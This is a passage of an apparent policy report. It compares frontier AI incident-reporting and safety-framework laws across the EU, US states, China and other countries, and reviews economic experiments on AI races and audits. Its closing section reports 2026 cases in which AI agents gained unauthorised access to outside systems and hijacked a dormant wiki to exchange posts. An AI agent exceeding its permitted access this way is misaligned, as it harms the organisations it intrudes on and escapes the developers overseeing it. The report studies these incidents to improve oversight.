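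On average, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had committed in advance to comparing 60 with 90 percent, and found no difference. They added the 10 percent treatment later, and South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but only 23 percent of the group facing a 60 percent risk. The drop from 64 to 56 percent is therefore less reliable than if they had assigned everyone to treatments at random.

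The evolutionary model predicts a much sharper response. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, at the model's main setting, Unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. The model matches the data better only with a lot of added randomness. The participants knew the exact risk, and raising it by half made no difference to how they played. This is discouraging for the idea that reports will slow a race by convincing competitors that the danger is larger than they thought.

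The players responded more to each other. In a simple statistical model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In a second model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the ratio was only about 1.3 for players who had just chosen Safe, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had not planned either analysis as a test of their main hypotheses.

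The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant when the model includes the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was instead associated with more Unsafe play. Falling behind may push careful players into taking risks, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

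In every treatment, both players could see each other's past choices, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the experiment can't measure the effect of disclosure. But it does show that people can have complete and truthful information about a rival and still choose Unsafe more often than not. If players tend to match what they see, publishing a company's poor safety record could make its rivals less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, but leave testing it to future work.

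### Language models in the same race

Some researchers have used language models as players instead of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for the human players. A researcher could simulate a cautious or a reckless industry by picking a different model.

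It is also unclear whether the models understand the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Its choices depended on the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the story was about technology companies, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. Larger models may understand the race better, but these experiments on language models are still weak evidence about AI companies.

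A simulation by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, comes closer to the question of disclosure. Language models played a user, a developer and a regulator, and in one version the user could see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust an AI system. In single-round games, this encouraged trust, enforcement and safe development when GPT-4o played all three roles, but produced little trust when Mistral Large did. The simulation also published the regulator's record rather than the developer's, so it did not test the kind of reporting that AI laws require.

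### Pledges, reviews and shaming

A safety framework resembles a country's pledge under the Paris Agreement, because each party writes its own promise and the others judge it. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such judgements change behaviour. It divided 195 students at a German university into groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05.

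The group also faced a catastrophe that would cost every member €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and the risk fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. The students faced a prisoner's dilemma. Including a starting sum, each would end up with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything, but whatever the others did, a student could expect to earn more by keeping their €1 chips. The group had no chance of avoiding the catastrophe unless students contributed some of those chips.

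Each group first chose a target, then its members made pledges, and finally they contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, they also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Reviews led groups to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but had much less effect on what they contributed. Groups reviewed at the end contributed the most, 19 percent more than groups without a review, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.112). If it is real, it would cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes followed through.

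Free riders, whom the researchers defined as students contributing five chips or fewer in the first stage, were rare in successful groups. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had an average of 0.09 free riders, compared with 1.66 in the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer. Part of this gap arises because free riders' low contributions directly reduce the group's total, but other members also cut their contributions after seeing someone hold back. A coverage gap in AI rules could do similar damage if companies subject to the rules respond to a careless company outside them by doing less themselves.

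Even in the treatment without reviews, the students could see each other's pledges and contributions, all measured in chips. They already had the comparable information that harmonised reporting is supposed to provide, and their contributions still fell short of their pledges. Countries' pledges in Paris were harder to compare, because some were to limit total emissions and others were to limit emissions relative to economic output or to a forecast. A common format would make such pledges easier to compare, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that it would make countries keep them.

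The students also graded themselves more generously than their fellow group members did. On a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), they gave themselves an average of 2.4 at the end, while their fellow group members gave them 3.6. That is a reason to be sceptical when an AI developer assesses its own compliance.

A government may find foreign criticism harder to ignore if its own voters respond to it. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested whether voters do, using survey experiments on the Paris Agreement with national samples in the United States. Criticism from foreign countries increased public support for compliance. It worked better against a country that had partly complied than against one that had done nothing, though a partial complier could weaken the effect by defending itself. Shaming might therefore help to keep allies to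 a shared AI rule, but it looks less promising against a rival that rejects the rule. The surveys also measured only opinions, which a government can disregard.

### From students to companies and states

Martin, Timmons and Lunn note in *How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?*, a review of 165 sources, that researchers control which influences are present in an economic game. A game can therefore disprove sweeping claims, such as the idea that people always act carefully once they can see what others are doing.

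The sizes of the effects don't carry over to AI companies. An online participant playing for £2 has no investors, lawyers or safety staff, and will probably never meet the other player again. A company might be more calculating than a student, or it might be more careful because it has a reputation to lose. The much larger stakes could also push companies either way, since they raise both the prize for winning and the losses from an accident. The AI race game also leaves out the harm an accident could do to rivals and the public.

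Governments differ even more from the people in these experiments. They have to consider elections and military threats, and their officials may deal with the same foreign counterparts for years. Participants in both the AI race and the climate game tended to match others' behaviour. Governments could plausibly do the same, but neither game shows how strong that tendency would be between the United States and China.

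### Auditors who do not depend on the company

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided the problem of small stakes because it involved working factories, professional auditors and a regulator with real powers. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit in a standard format. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

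The ordinary audit reports shared a format and were easy to compare, but many of them were false. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, while independent measurements found that 59 percent were above it. Most of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements. Gujarat's safeguards, which included a limit of three consecutive years for an audit firm at the same plant and the power to strike off dishonest auditors, did not prevent false reporting.

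Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

| Outcome | Change under the reformed system |
|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | Down 23 percentage points, or about 80% |
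| Average pollution | Down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Water pollution | Down 0.30 standard deviations |
| Air pollution | No significant change |
| Readings truly within the limit | Up 2.7 percentage points, not significant |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants in the reformed system. This suggests that the old incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reports. The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant in the reformed system received all three. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

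The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate. It also depended on enforcement. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. An honest report could therefore have serious consequences for a plant. The experiment shows that independent checking can make an existing safety floor more effective, but not that it helps where no such floor exists.

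Illinois requires AI developers to be audited but lets them hire their own auditors, which was the central weakness of the old Gujarat system. The law bans financial interests between the two, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits because there is no equivalent reading to repeat. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but they can't measure how dangerous its model is with similar precision. Before accepting a foreign audit under mutual recognition, a government would need to find out who chose and paid the auditor and whether anyone repeated the tests.

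## How far the reporting laws of major economies already match

Before accepting a report made under another country's law, a government has to know how the two laws differ. By December 2026 the European Union and three US states had passed laws that require frontier developers to report on severe risks. The EU rules and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. South Korea, Japan, China and the United Kingdom take other approaches, which only partly overlap with these laws.

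The table shows what each jurisdiction requires of the largest developers. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The New York entries come from the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU and Illinois entries come mainly from a comparison that METR updated in July 2026.

| | Who is covered | Risks covered | Documents due | Public or confidential | Incident deadlines | Outside audit | Penalties |
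|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Safety framework, model report | Confidential, with public summaries only where needed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside model testing, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
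| **California** | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control | Safety framework, model report, internal-use summaries | Framework and model report public, summaries confidential | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
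| **New York** | As California | As California | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As California | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois** | As California | As California | As California, plus an audit report and a disclosure statement | As California; audit report public with redactions | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Similar to California |
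| **South Korea** | AI businesses, with extra duties above 10^26 FLOP | General risks; no CBRN or loss-of-control category | Risk assessments | Reported to the government | None in the AI Basic Act | Not required | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| **Japan** | No binding duties specific to general-purpose AI | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| **China** | Public generative AI services able to influence public opinion | Mainly unlawful content, security and users' rights | Security assessment, algorithm filing | Filed with the regulator, which publishes a list of services | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Regulator's review at filing | Fines or suspension under existing laws |
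| **United Kingdom** | No general AI reporting law | None | None | None | None | None | None |

### Which developers have to report

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the states', so it covers many more models. CSIS counted them in May 2026 using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group. Both thresholds would cover the three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), but only the EU's would cover the fifteen or so between 10^25 and 10^26. The real number above the higher threshold is probably larger, because companies seldom publish how much computation they use and all three models date from 2025.

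European officials can also bring a smaller model under the rules or exempt a larger one. California officials can't do this themselves, but the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the department has to consider international standards and follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. California could therefore move closer to other jurisdictions, but only if its legislators vote for it.

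In California and New York, frontier developers below the revenue threshold have fewer duties but must still report incidents. The civil penalties apply only to companies above the threshold, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could break the law by not reporting an incident and still avoid those fines.

Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York and EU laws apply regardless of a developer's nationality. New York covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and the EU covers models on its market. A Chinese developer that sold a sufficiently large model in both places would have to report in both, but neither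 law would apply if it offered the model only in China.

### Risks and incidents

All four laws cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they define cyberattacks differently. The state laws count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which excludes attacks that a hacker directs step by step. The EU's category of cyber offence has no such restriction, so a developer has to consider how much its model would help a human attacker.

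Only the EU code names harmful manipulation, the risk that a model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, for instance through personalised deception. A company can reuse most of its California framework in Europe but needs to add an assessment of this risk. The state laws name autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft, which are not separate categories in the EU code.

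The definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the lists of risks. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the EU code requires the developer to report the theft within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. California and New York require a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so their laws would not oblige the developer to tell anyone right after the theft, when a warning to other companies and the police could be most useful.

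The states can also be stricter, because a developer there must report serious deception by its model even when no one comes to harm. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a developer under the EU code first decides whether such a near miss has materially undermined its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. If so, it updates its framework or model report. The AI Office may therefore learn of the event through a revised document rather than an incident report.

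Deadlines differ even for events that every law covers. If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies as a result, the developer has 10 days to report under the EU code, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but METR cites the section of the act that sets it at 72 hours. California's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, while New York's can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

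The EU's other deadlines are two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The voluntary code sets these deadlines. The AI Act itself requires developers to report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must still report but has no fixed deadline.

The contents of the reports differ even more than the deadlines. California and New York require the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Sending an amended report later is optional. Signatories of the EU code must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and say what they have done to correct it. A developer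 could quickly write the state report from the EU one, but an EU official would learn little from the state report alone about how to prevent a similar incident.

### Publication, checking and penalties

Developers' reports are confidential in the EU and public in California and New York. The EU's AI Office can see a developer's full reasoning but may never publish it. In the two states, anyone can read the framework and the summarised risk assessments, but state officials do not automatically receive the parts the developer has redacted. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

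This makes mutual recognition difficult in both directions. If California accepted the EU filing, Californians would lose the public document, as nomadsvagabonds objected. If the EU accepted the Californian document, the AI Office would lose the details it needs to judge whether the risks are acceptable. A developer could still meet both needs by preparing one full report for the AI Office and publishing a redacted version for the states, without either government recognising the other's rules.

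California and New York, like Illinois, can recognise equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reports. New York requires developers to send the state a copy at the same time as they report to federal authorities. Reporting to the EU's AI Office does not satisfy the requirement in California or New York.

The two states' laws are worded almost identically but have smaller differences. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A developer in California can choose a different reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries, but in New York a state office must agree to it. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services and can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so the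 two states' requirements could diverge without new legislation.

The outside checks in Illinois and the EU have different purposes, so neither could replace the other. METR describes the Illinois audit as procedural, because the auditor does not test whether the model is safe. Under the EU code, independent evaluators test the model itself. According to METR's summary, they should have adequate access, with at least 20 business days recommended before release, and developers should bring them back at least every six months for their most capable models. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

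Compulsory checking has been hard to pass elsewhere. According to CSIS, early versions of New York's law included it, and California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025, but both states removed it before the bills became law. New York also dropped protections for employees who report wrongdoing, which California, Illinois and the EU provide. These protections matter because employees may be the only people outside management who know that a report is false.

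The maximum penalties differ widely. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU limit of 3 percent is $300 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. A prosecutor could allege several violations, and the publicity might matter more to the company than either penalty. But a $1 million fine is small compared with the revenue a leading developer could lose by delaying a release, so the fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

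### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

Among the Asian countries, South Korea comes closest to the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that it was the only jurisdiction they studied outside the EU that had written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. An enforcement decree adds duties for models above a computation threshold, and developers must assess and manage risks. The act's stated concerns include critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but it does not mention weapons or loss of control.

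The act also creates no channel for reporting incidents. Under separate voluntary guidelines, banks and similar financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident might spread through the financial system, but these companies mostly use AI models and do not train them. A draft notice to operators above the computation threshold was open for consultation in mid-2026 and may fill part of this gap.

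Japan has a law promoting AI research and use, along with guidelines for business, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule aimed at general-purpose AI. They may be understating the pressure on companies, because a Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Under a 2026 guideline, government buyers use checklists to require testing of generative AI before release and after each major update, and suppliers have to report incidents. This is close to a reporting requirement, but only for developers that want government contracts.

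The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards, but companies choose whether to submit their models. The institute has no statutory mandate and cannot make a company change a model. British officials may know more about some frontier models than officials in countries with stricter laws, but that knowledge depends on the companies' continued goodwill.

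### What China requires before release

China's main rules apply to services, not to the training of large models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2023, cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers the main public chatbots. Officials review the filing before the service launches, so they can delay a release, which neither the EU nor the three states routinely do.

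The assessment concentrates on unlawful content, training data and users' rights, and applies regardless of how much computation went into the model. A small chatbot can therefore need a filing, while a much more powerful model that a company uses only for its own research does not. The US states instead exempt small models and require large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible marks on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file. The marks help people recognise synthetic material but give a regulator no information about a model's dangerous capabilities. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than those in the EU or the US states, but the rules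 cover cybersecurity in general. A model that deceived its developer without causing a security breach would probably not trigger them.

China has continued to add rules for particular uses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group came from Chinese institutions, lists April 2026 measures on AI services that imitate human interaction and May policy guidance on AI agents. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) also lists version 3.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September. A policy framework may shape later standards, but unlike a reporting statute, it does not oblige developers to report.

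Regulators in the United States and China could accept little of each other's filings as meeting their own requirements. A Chinese security assessment lacks the information about catastrophic risk that California requires, and most of the content that Chinese officials check is outside the scope of a Californian framework.

### The US federal position

No US federal law requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has instead tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

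The Trump administration became more concerned about safety in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials considered making companies prove that such models were safe before release. Trump's June order created only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government early access to their models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), this access can begin up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

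The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Officials can learn more from early access than from a written report, because they can run their own tests. But the public and other governments don't see the results, and a company can decline to take part.

The government has stronger powers outside this framework. On 12 June it used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. Companies might cooperate with a voluntary scheme because they fear a similar order. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information,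 other countries cannot judge whether the framework matches their own rules.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 commits its six signatories to audits, which neither California nor New York requires. However, the accord is an agreement with particular companies, so it places no duties on other developers, and a new competitor could enter the market without signing it.

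Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies.

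None of the three would override stronger state laws, so companies might still have to comply with several sets of rules. The recognition clauses in California and New York would reduce the overlap for incident reports if the federal version were at least as strict, but they would not merge the safety frameworks or the internal-use summaries. The White House's preferred approach would remove more duplication, but it could also remove the only binding reporting rules the United States now has.

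### Counting the rules across countries

Two studies from 2026 compared larger groups of countries, and both found that incident reporting is less developed than other parts of AI governance. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different samples and methods.

Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries or territories that have no frontier developer of their own, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China. Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and divided the relevant texts into individual provisions. They looked for severe-risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions with monitoring, and serious-incident reporting. When a completed search found no rule, they recorded its absence and asked an outside expert to check the results.

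A study of twenty jurisdictions found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas it examined, which suggests broad agreement about what AI governance should include. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies or bills that had not passed.

Eight jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had no such duty of their own, although EU law applies there. The other jurisdictions had 27 reporting provisions in total, only nine of them addressed to the companies that provide AI. Three of the nine were binding and in force, all in EU law.

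To work, a reporting duty should name who receives the report, which events trigger it, how long the company has and what happens if it fails to report. The researchers checked 27 provisions for these parts, and only three gave both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in the EU's AI Act, and the third was a Brazilian rule that gives the judiciary 72 hours to report problems with its own use of generative AI. Nineteen of the 27 stated no consequence.

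Of 136 provisions on testing or verification, only two, one in the EU and one in South Korea, were binding rules that required developers to have their models evaluated. Ninety allowed or required self-assessment, and thirty allowed or required an independent check. Most provisions named a type of test without defining a passing result. Two countries could therefore both require "safety testing" and receive results that officials could not compare.

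These figures measure what the texts contain, so they do not show whether companies comply. They also favour the EU, because the researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act. As Japan shows, companies can face real pressure even where the study counts few binding rules. Still, the bias towards the EU is unlikely to explain why so many countries have no duty to report incidents at all, since the study used a broad definition of a serious incident from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

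The World Internet Conference used public information up to August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. It gave each country one of five grades on each of 22 indicators, which were grouped into six dimensions such as institutions and technical safety. The report treats the top two grades as a sign of relatively stable arrangements.

| Indicator | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
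|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Disclosure and transparency reporting | More than 40% |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Sharing risk information and joint exercises across borders | Less than 30% |
| Mutual recognition of certificates and cross-border enforcement | Less than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |

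The one-quarter figure in this study is compatible with the larger share that Schwab and colleagues found, because a country can have a reporting provision without stable arrangements for using it. The World Internet Conference's grades also require more judgement than counting provisions. Its sample of 13 high-income and 11 other countries is not representative of the world, and the report warns against treating the results as a ranking.

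CSIS reached a more optimistic conclusion after comparing nine frameworks, all of which required a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. But six of the nine were US state laws or bills, and one was a proposal from Anthropic. Many of the same people also worked on several of the frameworks. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported an earlier Californian bill and then led a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the EU code and the Californian policy report. CSIS attributes the similarity to this shared work rather than to other governments simply copying the EU. Its comparison shows that a connected group of American and European experts can agree on a model, but it is weaker evidence that China or India would adopt it.

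All of these counts will soon be out of date. Buza and Yönt Gökcen report that in September 2026 alone, Australian legislators introduced an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill, and 20 governments and the EU adopted a joint call for control of frontier AI models.

### Where a common minimum exists

The EU and the three states have nearly the same minimum requirements on four points. Large developers must write a safety framework and assess the risks of CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. They must report on a new model by the time they release it. They must also tell a government if a loss of control kills someone. These duties already apply, or soon will, to most American frontier companies, because they sell their models in both markets.

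Some of the remaining differences would be easy to remove. A developer that reported every incident within two days, and every imminent threat to life within 24 hours, would meet all the deadlines in the four laws. Officials could agree on a single incident form without giving up any of their powers. They could also add the theft of model weights to the states' definition of an incident, and add serious deception by a model to the EU's definition. Both systems would then be more useful as warnings.

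Governments are further from agreeing on publication, audits and penalties because they have made different choices about who should hold companies to account. The EU relies mainly on a regulator that can see confidential evidence and impose large fines. California and New York rely more on public documents, and Illinois adds a private auditor. A common template would not show which approach works best, and a government might reasonably refuse to give up its own until there is better evidence.

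A strict law might also raise standards elsewhere without any agreement. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether the EU code will do this. One is that other countries will gain little, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans fuller documents than anyone else. The other is that standards will rise elsewhere, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both could be right about different duties, since better safeguards in a model would benefit users everywhere, but a confidential report to the AI Office would still be confidential in California.

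The Western laws and China's share no comparable minimum. Both require some form of report to the government around the release of an AI product and after a serious incident, but the reports cover different products, risks and events. To reassure each other about dangerous capabilities, the United States and China would need to create a new reporting duty, and the United States would first need a federal law or agreement that bound all its developers.

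## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were reported

In 2026, AI agents from at least four companies gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by acting on its own, such as by browsing websites or running programs. The developers were mostly testing the agents internally when this happened, and they largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

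| Case | Access | Company aware | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 11 July | 19–20 July | European Commission, by 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Google and three companies | May | Probably by late July | No known notice | 19 September, after a newspaper's questions |
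| Anthropic and three companies | Before 30 July | Before 30 July | European Commission, before publication | 30 July |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | European Commission, date withheld | Early September, after outside researchers found it |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, made the first public disclosure, on 16 July. It reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI began investigating on 19 July and realised the next day that its own models were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI published a notice on 21 July.

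OpenAI also notified the European Commission before going public, officials said in Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The notice therefore came at most a day or so after OpenAI understood what had happened.

In the first public notice, OpenAI (2026) gave no date for the intrusion or its discovery, and named no victim besides Hugging Face. A week later, it added that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services, which it did not name, and a few more accounts during other tests.

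OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff had decided the test could continue. About a month before that, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. A regulator would want to know about these warnings early, because they bear on whether OpenAI could have prevented the breach. OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour, which no reporting law required it to do.

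### OpenAI and the Australian government

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Canberra time, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

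Staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the government believed at the time that no personal information had been accessed.

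Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, about 55 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and 29 afterwards. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

The email named a Medicare statistics page, but the agent had reached four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI later apologised, saying that it had wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

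### Google, Anthropic and the German wiki

Google's Gemini accessed websites belonging to three companies in May, while an outside firm, Irregular, was testing the model's hacking skills. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the delay at nearly two months, which would mean Google knew by late July.

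Google explained its silence by saying that the episode did not involve misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling it "mistaken identity", because the model thought the websites were part of the test and stopped each time. This makes no difference to the three companies whose websites the model entered, though it may be a fair description of the model's behaviour. A reporting rule that depends on the developer's view of the model's motives would let the developer decide whether to report such cases.

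Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had accessed three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had briefed the European Commission beforehand, and published a detailed report on the incidents.

In a fifth case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange about 18,000 posts. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, which will not say when it received the report. The date matters because the AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay".

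Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents within weeks of OpenAI's July notice. This fits the claim that companies disclose more readily when their rivals do, but the Hugging Face case may have prompted Anthropic and Meta to check their own records. Google is a counterexample, as *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described it as one of the only AI developers that had not yet disclosed a lapse.

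These few cases cannot show how many incidents go unreported. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, researchers found the wiki, and journalists made the Gemini case public. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search billions of past runs. The public will not learn of an incident if nobody outside the developer notices it and the developer never looks for it. Companies may also have filed confidential reports with the California state government.

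### Did US state law require a report?

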